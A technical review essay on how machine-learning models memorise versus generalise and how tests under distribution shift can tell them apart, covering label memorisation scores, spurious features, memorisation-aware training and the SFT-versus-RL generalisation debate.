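# Memorisation and generalisation in testing AI systems under distribution shift

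## What memorisation, generalisation and distribution shift mean

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Its developers adjust it until its answers fit a body of training data, then try it on further examples, called the test set. Memorisation is the storing of details of particular training examples, whether those details are true facts, exceptions or errors. Generalisation is giving right answers on cases that were not in the training data. A model may answer a test item correctly because it stored that item, or a close copy, during training, or because it learned a regularity that also covers items outside the training data. The difference matters most under distribution shift, when the data a model is given in testing or use differ from the data it trained on. A stored answer may then be out of date or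 missing, and a regularity may no longer hold.

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) ask when a model should memorise, when it should generalise, and how a test could show convincingly which it did. Their paper, *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, is a conceptual survey by 25 researchers from AI and cognitive science and reports no experiments. In their view, people set the expectation beforehand for each task. Recognising an unfamiliar vase as a vase calls for generalisation, answering a factual question or reasoning from a legal precedent calls for memory, and proving a theorem calls for both. That seems right, but the tester must still decide what each test item calls for.

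### Five cases

A fact here means an item that no rule in the data predicts, such as the capital of France. A good system stores the answer or looks it up. A system that generalised instead would have to guess from some pattern, such as that a country's capital is its largest city. This guess is right for France but wrong for Turkey, where it gives Istanbul instead of Ankara.

Who is president of the United States is also a fact, but the stored answer stays true for less time than in the Paris example. Ilievski and colleagues give "Biden is the president" as an example of harmful memorisation, and a model whose training data end in 2024 would get the question wrong from 20 January 2025 onwards. But generalising would not have helped, because no rule yields the name of the next president, and a system that stored nothing could not answer who held the office in 2023. A good system stores the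 name with its dates and looks up the current president, or else states when its information ends.

Addition is a rule, meaning a regularity that determines the answers to many cases, seen and unseen. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses it as an example of something a network should not store as a list. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and more than 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers. A system that only stores sums can answer those in its training data but not the rest.

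English verbs such as "jump" form the past tense by rule, while irregular forms such as "went" have to be learned individually. A good system adds the regular ending to verbs it has never seen and memorises the irregular ones. A system that only applied the rule would produce "goed", as small children do, and one that only memorised could not form the past tense of a newly coined verb. Linguists have long argued over whether people need two separate mechanisms for this. Farné and colleagues observe that modern neural networks do both within a single architecture.

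Wrong or random answers in the training data are called label noise. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat as a dog, a good system should normally let the many correctly labelled cats outweigh the error. A system that memorises the label instead will call that photograph a dog, and perhaps similar photographs too. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, adds that the other cats can correct the label only if the training set contains enough cats of that sort. If the example is the only one of its kind, the learner has nothing to check the label against, and as long as most labels are right, its best option is to accept the label. Building on this reasoning, he proves a theorem about data with a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up much of the data. To come close to the best possible accuracy on such data, a learner has to memorise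 rare cases. To a learner, a correct exception such as "went" and the mislabelled cat are both departures from a pattern. Farné and colleagues find the same in their mathematical model, where nothing in the training data distinguishes a fact from label noise.

### Three meanings of "memorised"

The narrowest meaning of memorisation is verbatim reproduction. A tester gives a language model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues it word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls this criterion discoverable memorisation. Some models can reproduce very long passages this way. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found ten times more memorisation of some books in Meta's Llama 3 models than the paper's worst-case estimate. It also reports that a highly memorised book could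 be rebuilt from a single snippet of its text.

A model can reproduce training text word for word without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trivial example. A capable model asked to repeat a sentence will do so perfectly, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. The paper then shows the same flaw in a serious procedure, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence. The procedure succeeds with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The paper therefore proposes that testers run the same procedure on comparable text from outside the training data, and claim memorisation only where it does clearly better on the training text.

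The open model OLMo 2 32B completed the next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly for about 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data. It did so about 24% as often for unseen passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall was ordinary predictability. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) makes a similar division using a model's attention weights, the numbers that govern how much each word draws on earlier ones. It distinguishes passages that a model guesses using its general command of the language from passages that it recalls because the training set held many copies.

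Verbatim tests also miss some of what a model has memorised. A model can know that Paris is the capital of France without being able to recite any training document that says so, and *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn facts this way.

Feldman's definition does not depend on copying. Train a model on the full training set many times over and record how often it gives a certain example's label. Then take that one example out, train again as many times, and record how often the model gives the label anyway. The label memorisation score is the difference between the two rates:

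$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $A$ is the training procedure, $h$ is a model it produces, $(x_i,y_i)$ is the example with its label, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is $S$ without that example. Probabilities are needed because training involves chance, for instance in the model's random starting values.

If a photograph of a bird in an odd pose is in the training set, 95% of the models might name the species correctly, compared with 20% if it is left out. The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so the label counts as memorised under a threshold such as 0.5, which Feldman suggests. An ordinary portrait of the same species might score only 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, because the models can usually learn to identify it from the other pictures. The cat with the wrong label might score 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. The formula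 counts an answer as right if it matches the label, even when the label is false, so a high score is evidence that the model stored something, but not that it was worth storing.

Computing the score directly from its definition is impractical for real datasets, because with 50,000 examples a tolerable margin of error would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Each example is then absent from the training data of about 30% of the models, so the same set of models can be used to estimate every example's score. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used 2,000 models. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples scored 0.3 or more. Among the high-scoring examples, Feldman and Zhang found unusual but correctly labelled pictures as well as outliers and mislabelled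 ones. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise much research for failing to distinguish these kinds of example, so that a method for suppressing noise also discards the rare valid cases.

Feldman shows that the average memorisation score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data, because an example removed from the training set is a new case for the model. A model with 100% accuracy on the training data and 80% on new data therefore has an average score of about 0.20.

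For text, researchers replace the chance of giving the right label with another measure of how well the model handles a passage, such as the share of next words it predicts correctly. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) describes this form of counterfactual memorisation, which again compares models trained on the passage with models that were not. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a string counts as memorised only once the model does better on it than it could ever have done by learning the language without that string.

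People also say a model is "just memorising" when it relies on familiar patterns to answer a question that requires reasoning. For example, when the numbers in a well-known puzzle are changed, the model still gives the original answer. This is the loosest meaning and has no agreed formula. The stored material need not come from a single text. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from many partly overlapping near-copies.

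A model can memorise an example in one of the three senses but not in another. Suppose a riddle appears on a thousand web pages. A model trained on them recites it word for word and gives the stock answer even after someone has altered the riddle, so it has memorised the riddle in two of the senses. But the label memorisation score for any one page is close to zero, because deleting that page leaves 999 others. The bird in the odd pose has a high score, although the model recites nothing. So if one researcher reports that a model memorises little and another that it memorises a lot, they may well have measured different things.

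### Kinds of distribution shift

For an input $x$ with right answer $y$, $p(x)$ describes how often each kind of input occurs, and $p(y|x)$ describes which answers go with a given input. Either can change without the other.

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the correct answers to them stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. Testing a model on addition with longer numbers than it saw in training is also covariate shift. Such test data are called out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different distribution than the training data.

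In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. The question about the president is a pure example, because its wording stays the same while its answer changes. In most real cases, the inputs change too. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in the answers is ill-defined where training and test inputs do not overlap, because there are no shared inputs on which to compare the answers. A tester who sees accuracy fall on entirely new material may therefore be unable to tell how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar questions and how much from changed answers.

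The mix of subgroups can change too. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts like those in real applications, uses the term subpopulation shift when the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions, and distinguishes this from testing on groups that were absent from training. Suppose a model is right on 98% of satellite images from one region and 60% from another. Its overall accuracy is 94.2% if the first region supplies 90% of the images, but 79% if it supplies half. For this reason, *WILDS* typically scores a model by its performance on its worst group. The groups can also be the classes the model is meant to predict. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a disease whose symptoms stay the same while the share of infected people differs between the training and test populations.

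These shifts affect stored facts and learned rules differently. Someone who can add can also handle longer numbers, which a memorised list of sums would not cover. When an election changes who holds an office, the stored name becomes wrong, and generalising from old data cannot correct it. A change in the mix of cases can make formerly rare ones common, which favours a model that has stored them.

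Ilievski and colleagues list ways to measure how far test data differ from training data, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, which compare the distributions of features in the two sets. For language models, the usual substitute is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. All of these measures use only the inputs, so they would not detect a change in the correct answer to a question, such as when a country has a new president.

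### Undergeneralisation and overgeneralisation

Undergeneralisation is changing the answer when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Ilievski and colleagues mention image models that degrade when the camera is slightly disturbed and language models whose performance depends heavily on the choice of prompt. Overgeneralisation is confidently applying a pattern to a case where it does not hold, as in saying "goed" for "went". Ilievski and colleagues classify hallucination (fluent statements that depart from the source material) as overgeneralisation, along with predictions about a person based on statistics about that person's demographic group.

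A model can fail to generalise without having memorised any examples. One such model is a classifier that tells oranges from avocados by colour alone. If colour separates the fruits in the training data, the classifier can score perfectly, and tests on similar pictures won't reveal the problem. But it will probably label an unripe, green orange "avocado". Colour is then a spurious feature, one that goes with the right answer in training but not in use.

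A test needs two kinds of change to catch both errors. Ilievski and colleagues call a change adversarial if it keeps the right answer the same, and counterfactual if it is small but alters the right answer. Rewording a sum is an adversarial change, while changing one digit is a counterfactual one. Using only one kind is risky, since a model that ignored every change would look perfectly stable under rewording.

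Memorisation can cause a model to undergeneralise or overgeneralise. A model that memorised a question in one exact wording may undergeneralise, failing when the wording changes. It may also overgeneralise, for example by giving the memorised answer to a famous puzzle when asked a different puzzle that resembles it. Knowing which of these errors a model made is therefore only weak evidence of what caused it.

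### Why accuracy needs splitting

Ilievski and colleagues combine these ideas in a framework for evaluation. It covers statistical methods, such as neural networks, which fit a model to data; analytical methods, which work from explicit rules or theories; and instance-based methods, which keep past examples and compare new cases with them. The framework gives each of these three families a plus or a minus on ten properties and names a type of test for each property. It pairs correct inference on similar data with ordinary train-test splits, robustness to shift with altered and shifted tasks, and memorisation of training samples with factual questions and precedents. Only instance-based methods get a plus for memorisation. This seems inconsistent with researchers being able to rebuild a book from a neural network, unless the plus means reliable recall on demand, as the paper's wording suggests.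 Ilievski and colleagues based the ratings on judgement rather than measurements. The pairing of properties with tests is more useful than the ratings because it rules out using a single number for all ten properties.

The single number in general use is accuracy on a test set that comes from the same source as the training data. It is a well-founded estimate of how a model will do on more data of that sort. It cannot show how the answers came about. The answer 42 to 17 + 25 is the same whether the model added or remembered. Consider an invented test of 100 questions and two systems, one that stores everything and calculates nothing and one that does the opposite:

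| Questions | Right answers, storing system | Right answers, calculating system |
|---|---|---|
| 40 capitals | 40 | 0 |
| 20 sums that were in the training data | 20 | 20 |
| 40 sums that were not | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

Both systems have an overall accuracy of 60%. The calculating system is the better choice for new sums and the other is the better choice for capitals, but the overall accuracy doesn't show this.

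Accuracy on the training data does not separate memorisation from generalisation. One definition, "exact memorisation", counts a training passage as memorised if the model's top guess for its next word is correct. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Memorization in deep learning* that this only measures accuracy, since a model can also get the next word right from general patterns. A supposedly unseen test set is also unreliable if its questions leaked into the training data. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks from before its release and much worse on later ones.

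A model can recall only facts that appeared in its training data, so a test of recall has to use material from that data, while a test of generalisation has to exclude it. Farné and colleagues therefore compute two error rates for the same model, one for the random "fact" labels in the training set and one for applying the rule to new inputs. A stronger penalty on complex solutions during training can lower the error on new inputs but worsen the recall of facts, and an evaluator who measured only the error on new inputs would see just the improvement. In their set-up the evaluator knows which labels came from the rule and which were random, but nobody has this information for the text that a large language model trains on.

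## Training experiments: what memorisation does when the data change

Researchers who train small models choose the training data themselves and often plant errors in it. They then remove or change part of the data, train again and compare the results.

In 2020 Feldman and Zhang used this method to test whether memorised examples are useful. They deleted the ImageNet training pictures with a memorisation score of 0.3 or more and retrained the network. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number of pictures was deleted at random. The memorised pictures therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though they included outliers and mislabelled pictures.

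A difference of 0.8 points is small, and the deletion removed useful and useless pictures together, so Feldman and Zhang also looked for single training pictures that helped with single test pictures. They measured influence much as they had measured memorisation, but compared how often the models got a *test* picture right with and without a given training picture. They counted a pair if the training picture scored at least 0.25 for memorisation and raised accuracy on a test picture of the same class by at least 0.15. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test pictures, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test pictures, only one training picture had so large an effect, and in most pairs the two pictures visibly resemble each other. This fits Feldman's theorem that a learner has to memorise rare cases when the data have a long tail. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST,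 whose handwritten digits vary little.

The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so a rare kind of bird in one set was likely to appear in the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show what effect memorised exceptions have when the data shift.

### Cows, camels and memorised exceptions

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which memorising exceptions does harm. A classifier has to tell cows from camels. In the training pictures most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, while in the test pictures each animal appears equally often on both. The background is a spurious feature, and the cows on sand and camels on grass in the training pictures are the exceptions.

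In the mathematical version, the label $y$ is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and $a$ is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Each picture is a list of numbers in three parts:

$$x=(x_y,\;\gamma x_a,\;\epsilon)$$

The core feature $x_y$ depends only on the animal and the spurious feature $x_a$ only on the background. The last part, $\epsilon$, consists of $d$ random numbers that differ from picture to picture and are unrelated to the animal or the background. These numbers, which Bayat and colleagues call example-specific features, represent irrelevant pixels. The factor $\gamma$ makes the background a stronger signal than the animal, so the model learns it sooner. In the simulations $\gamma$ is 5, and background and animal agree in 90% of the training pictures but only 50% of the test pictures.

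Suppose 900 of 1,000 training pictures fit the pattern. In the first simulated case, the pictures have no example-specific features. The model relies on the background at first and soon classifies the 900 correctly. The remaining error comes from the 100 exceptions, and the model can remove it only by using the core feature, the animal, because nothing else in the input separates a cow on sand from a camel on sand. Training therefore shifts weight from the background to the animal, and the model learns to classify new pictures correctly on either background.

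In the second case, the example-specific features are present. The model again learns to use the background first, but it can now remove the error on the 100 exceptions by memorising their specks. With enough random specks in each picture, their pattern barely overlaps with the pattern in any other, so the model can attach the label "cow" to one picture's specks without disturbing its other answers. Once it has done this for every exception, the training error is close to zero. Training changes the model only to reduce that error, so the model stops changing before it has learned to rely on the animal. It therefore labels a new picture of a cow on sand, which has different specks, as a camel.

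Theorem 2.2 of the paper states this for a linear classifier, one that adds up its inputs with fixed weights. It takes the limit in which the number of training examples $n$ grows, the penalty $\lambda$ on large weights shrinks to zero while $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ still grows, and background and animal agree in more than 50.1% of the training examples. Accuracy on the training set then tends to 100% in both cases. If the spread $\sigma_\epsilon$ of the example-specific features goes to zero, the prediction for a new example tends to the true label $y$. If $\sigma_\epsilon$ stays above zero, the prediction tends to the background $a$, provided that

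$$d\gg\log n \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma\gg\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m},$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples that fit the pattern. The first condition keeps the patterns of different pictures from overlapping. The second ensures that training picks up the background before anything else.

A classifier that uses only the background would score 50% on the balanced test pictures, the same as chance. It would score 90% on test pictures with the same mix as the training set, which might satisfy a developer. The theorem covers only linear models with two classes, and it assumes that the spurious feature is the easier one to learn. Under those conditions, it shows that the spurious feature does lasting damage only in combination with memorisation.

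### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues turn the argument into a training method. A model that has stored an exception gets it right, but a model that never saw that picture gets it wrong, so predictions on unseen examples show where the background misleads. To obtain such predictions for the whole training set, they use an existing technique called cross-risk minimisation, which trains two networks on random halves of the data and lets each predict the other's half. They adjust these held-out probabilities for how often each prediction was right and add their logarithm to the new classifier's raw scores $f(x_i)$ during training:

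$$\ell\big(\operatorname{softmax}(f(x_i)+\log \bar p^{\,\mathrm{ho}}(\cdot\mid x_i)),\;y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the held-out probability of "cow" is 95% for a cow on grass and 5% for a cow on sand. Before the new classifier has learned anything, its loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, on the first picture and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, on the second. Without the added term, both losses would be about 0.69. Training therefore concentrates on the cow on sand, and learning to use the background lowers the loss little further because the added term already supplies that information.

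The paper tests memorisation-aware training on four datasets: Waterbirds (pictures of water and land birds against matching or mismatched backgrounds), CelebA (celebrity portraits), MultiNLI (sentence pairs) and CivilComments (online comments). The table gives percentage accuracy on average and for the worst group, such as water birds on land.

| Dataset | Standard training, average | Standard training, worst group | Memorisation-aware, average | Memorisation-aware, worst group |
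|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 72.6 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 95.6 | 47.2 | 92.4 | 90.5 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments | 83.1 | 69.5 | 84.3 | 74.0 |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose 43 points and average accuracy fell about 3. The average also fell on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, presumably because the spurious feature had helped with the majority. Anyone choosing between the two methods by average accuracy would pick standard training on three of the four datasets.

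Two rival methods, logit correction (90.5%) and automatic feature reweighting (90.4%), did better on the worst group in Waterbirds. All the figures in the table also depend on group labels in the validation set, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training. Without those labels, the method still reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.9% on CelebA, but only 68.1% on CivilComments, where standard training reached 67.2% and a rival method 72.2%.

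Bayat and colleagues also estimated memorisation scores for the Waterbirds pictures. Under standard training, the mismatched pictures had higher scores than the matched ones, as the theory predicts. Memorisation-aware training lowered the scores and made them more similar across the groups. This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it, because the method also gives the exceptions more weight, which might help the worst group regardless of any change in memorisation.

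The paper treats some memorisation as harmless. In a further experiment, where models predict a number from noisy training data, it distinguishes three kinds, which it calls good, bad and ugly. In the good case, example-specific features were weak, and the model learned the true curve and used those features to store the leftover errors, which did no harm at new points. In the bad case, the features were ten times stronger, and the model relied on them and learned the curve only in part, as in the cow example. In the ugly case, there were no such features, so the model had to distort the curve itself to fit every wrong value, and its predictions for new points failed.

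Removing the example-specific features thus fixed the cow classifier but ruined this model, because this model's training data contained label noise. Every cow and camel was labelled correctly, so one rule could fit them all. No simple rule fits wrong values, so a model that trains until it reproduces them has to store them somewhere. All three models had a training loss below one millionth, so only new data could show which kind of memorisation had taken place.

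### Rare features in new combinations

In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion about memorisation. They prove that a model can combine things it has memorised separately to answer correctly on examples unlike any in its training data.

Their assumptions are strong. The right answer is a weighted sum of features, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Features occur independently, each example contains only a few, and their frequencies fall off steeply, so some features appear in many examples and others only once. There are far more features than examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data equally well. Of these, the learner takes the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, reaches the same solution if it starts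 from zero.

For example, suppose two common features are worth 2 and 3, and the model has seen both often enough to learn these values. If a training example contains both of them and one rare feature, and its answer is 12, the rare feature must be worth 7. The model can work out from another example, in the same way, that a second rare feature is worth 4. It can then answer 11 for an example that contains both rare features, although it has never seen that pair. This subtraction works only if a training example contains at most one unknown feature, and Zhou and colleagues show that most examples meet this condition when feature frequencies fall steeply. Each rare value carries the noise of the single example it came from, so the expected squared error on examples that combine $t$ such features is at most about $\sigma^2 t$. Without noise, the error goes to zero as the data grow.

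In the next experiment, neural networks had to add up three handwritten digits shown in pictures. The digit 9 was the rarest in training, and every test example contained at least one 9, mostly in combinations absent from training. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well. One that took all three pictures as a single input did much worse. Another version added characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, with each character appearing exactly once. Networks that memorised these characters could handle test examples with two of them. Networks did worse if a strong penalty on large weights had prevented memorisation, or if their design did not allow them to combine parts.

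Both papers prove their results for linear models that are more or less free to fit every training example, so their opposite conclusions must come from the data. In the cow example, the specks in one picture never recur, and memorising them removes the training error that would have led the model to learn to recognise the animal. In the sums used by Zhou and colleagues, a rare feature has the same value wherever it occurs, and a model can learn that value only by memorising it. These features are also independent of one another, so none of them are spurious. The shift in the cow example breaks a link between background and answer, whereas in the sums each feature keeps its value and only the combinations are new. A real dataset can contain both situations. A model trained on a photograph of an unusual breed of cow on sand would benefit from memorising the look of the breed but not the specks.

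### Suppressing memorisation inside a network

An experimenter can limit what a network stores about individual pictures instead of changing the data. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training picture a fixed, randomly chosen extra label, drawn from 100,000 possible labels for ImageNet. A single added layer, the random-label head, was trained to predict this label from the network's final internal features. Since the label has nothing to do with what the picture shows, the head can succeed only if the features identify that particular picture. Training the head does not change the rest of the network. By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the ImageNet random labels correctly, even though the network itself had trained only on correct class names.

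The head can also be used to discourage memorisation. Becker and colleagues added a penalty that grows when the head succeeds, which pushes the network towards features that do not single out individual pictures. On the full ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, while training accuracy fell. On the much smaller CIFAR-100, the same penalty lowered test accuracy. It did so with two different network designs, so the dataset is a more likely cause than the design.

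To check this, Becker and colleagues trained on fractions of ImageNet. The smaller the fraction, the more the network memorised, but suppressing memorisation improved test accuracy only when most of the data remained. When they added label noise, penalising memorisation brought substantial gains. On a version of ImageNet in which many classes had very few pictures, it left the network unable to recognise the rare classes. They suggest that when a class has many pictures, the features those pictures share reflect the class itself, but when it has few, the shared features may be accidents of the sample, and resemblance to one stored picture is a better guide. This hypothesis fits the results and agrees with Feldman's theory.

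The gain on ImageNet is compatible with Feldman and Zhang's finding that memorised pictures are useful there. Feldman and Zhang deleted the pictures, along with whatever they taught about ordinary features, whereas Becker and colleagues kept every picture. It is also unclear how much memorisation the penalty removed. With the penalty on the last of 12 layers, heads on layers 2 to 6 predicted the random labels better than before, so part of the memorisation had moved to earlier layers. Applying the penalty to all 12 layers stopped memorisation throughout, but test accuracy did not improve.

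### Language models that store wrong answers

Language models can memorise wrong answers without losing the rule that those answers break. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. In 5% of the sums, every digit of the answer was wrong, so that an ordinary slip in addition would not produce it. By the end of training, the models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and solved nearly all of the new sums correctly.

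The models learned to add before they learned the errors. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. After about 4,000 training steps, the models answered such sums correctly, even though they had seen only the wrong answers to them. From about step 5,000, they began to give the memorised wrong answers instead. Du and colleagues do not claim that models always learn in this order. In grokking, a model memorises first and generalises much later.

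Du and colleagues then looked for the right answer inside the trained model using the logit lens, which shows what a model would answer if it stopped at an intermediate layer. They applied it to the first digit of the answer. For sums with a stored error, layer 2 gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the stored one about 10%. At layer 3, it was correct about 0% of the time and matched the stored error about 100%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right only about 22% of the time, well below the 50% at layer 2, so the model was evidently still adding and replaced the result late in the process.

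A second task shows that the stored answers depend on the reasoning. The models learned invented facts, for instance that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and then had to name the person Adam's mentor has a crush on. Some training questions again had wrong answers. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model also became worse at giving the stored wrong answers, even though a model could store a wrong answer without working out who the mentor is.

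A memorised wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the rule. Du and colleagues suggest that a small change to the question may be enough to stop the model recalling the memorised answer, so that it gives the correct one. However, they used noise rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, and they expect generalisation to collapse at higher rates. The new sums used the same range of numbers as the training sums, so the experiment did not test longer numbers.

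Heavy memorisation of facts can be a good starting point for generalisation. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught pretrained language models invented facts, with a meaningless token between two names in place of a relation such as "mother". After 20 passes over 100 facts per relation, a small Qwen model answered ordinary questions about them with an accuracy of 0.36. One more pass over 50 of the facts, this time with a proper question, raised accuracy to 0.76. The model could then answer questions about facts left out of that pass, in wordings it had not trained on and, to a good extent, in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

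More rote learning in the first stage gave better results. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings after the second stage rose from 0.35 with 3 first-stage passes to 0.89 with 6 and 0.98 with 10. The effect held in eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models generalised only to new wordings of the question, since they had to store the facts in any case. Wu and colleagues warn that someone could use the second stage to attach a harmful meaning to facts that a model has stored.

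### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared how models trained with each method perform when the rules of a task change.

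In the card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards into a calculation that equals 24, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. The test instructions gave them values of 11, 12 and 13 instead. In the navigation task, the model follows instructions to move through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to answer with relative ones such as "left". Both tasks had a text version and an image version. In the image versions, the test images also differed from the training images, with red suits instead of black and cities around the world instead of New York.

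Chu and colleagues gave a Llama model with 11 billion parameters some initial SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal computing power. The table gives the results under the changed conditions, as the percentage of games solved for the card games and the percentage of single steps that were right for relative directions.

| Task and change | Starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
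|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards in images, new card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, relative directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, relative directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards in images, red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved the results in all six rows, and further SFT lowered them. The gains from RL varied widely, and in the text card game with new values, the RL model still failed 85% of the time. RL also relied on a verifier, a program that checks each attempt and lets the model try again. RL raised accuracy under the new card values by about 6 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 points with a single check. RL also needed some SFT first. It failed when applied directly to the base model, because the answers were too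 unstructured to earn rewards, and it could not repair a model that had already had too much SFT.

The paper defines memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but it measures accuracy under changed rules. A model that still counts a king as 10 after the rules change isn't necessarily copying any particular game. It may have learned to play well and to ignore the sentence about card values, because that sentence never varied during training.

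Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The moves were always called up, down, left and right in training, but had new names in the test, such as numbers or arbitrary symbols. As in the earlier study, SFT models did well under the training rules and mostly collapsed under the new ones. Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" test, which announced the new names but accepted only the old ones. A model that had lost the ability to solve the puzzle would fail this test too. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 93% of the fake puzzles, which showed that it could still play Sokoban but kept using the old names despite the instructions.

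They then changed the training data in two ways. They gave the moves different random names in each example and replaced bare answers with demonstrations that included written-out reasoning (chain of thought). The table shows the percentage of Sokoban puzzles that the Qwen model solved.

| Training | Training rules | Moves named by arbitrary symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
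| SFT, bare answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| SFT, varied names, bare answers | 91 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 3 |
| SFT, varied names and reasoning | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| RL | 90 | 55 | 10 | 0 |

Varying the names in training solved the problem with instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles. Reasoning helped with harder puzzles and, in the card game, with changed rules. SFT with reasoning and fixed instructions solved 90% of card games both when face cards counted as 5 and when they counted as 7, while RL solved 80% and 87%. RL still did better in one comparison, the five-card game with a Llama model, where it solved 37% of games and the best SFT model solved 23%.

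Some features of the study favour SFT. The demonstrations with reasoning came from another Qwen model that had already been trained with RL on each task, so the SFT models benefited indirectly from RL. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the version of the model with the best average over the tests, including those with changed rules, which a developer facing an unknown shift could not do. On Sokoban, the Llama model with RL solved only 43% of puzzles under the training rules, so it was a weak baseline. Varying the names also brings the training data closer to the test, because the shift is smaller for a model trained on hundreds of naming schemes than for one trained on a single scheme. This does not weaken the explanation for the original failure, but it makes the result more a finding about data than about methods.

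Two papers from 2026 take the dispute beyond these games. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to the amount of data. During RL a model learns from many attempts of its own, called rollouts. SFT generalised much better when it had as many correct attempts to learn from as RL had, and it did as well as RL when the total number of attempts was equal. Demonstrations from a careful mixture of sources also worked much better than ones from a single larger model, and with both changes SFT overtook RL. The experiments used Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that the studies behind the slogan differ in their conditions. For example, Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought, and another well-known study trained only briefly. It adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps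 its old abilities rather than whether it acquires new ones. This last point applies to the navigation results above, where the model got 80.8% of steps right at the outset and SFT destroyed that ability.

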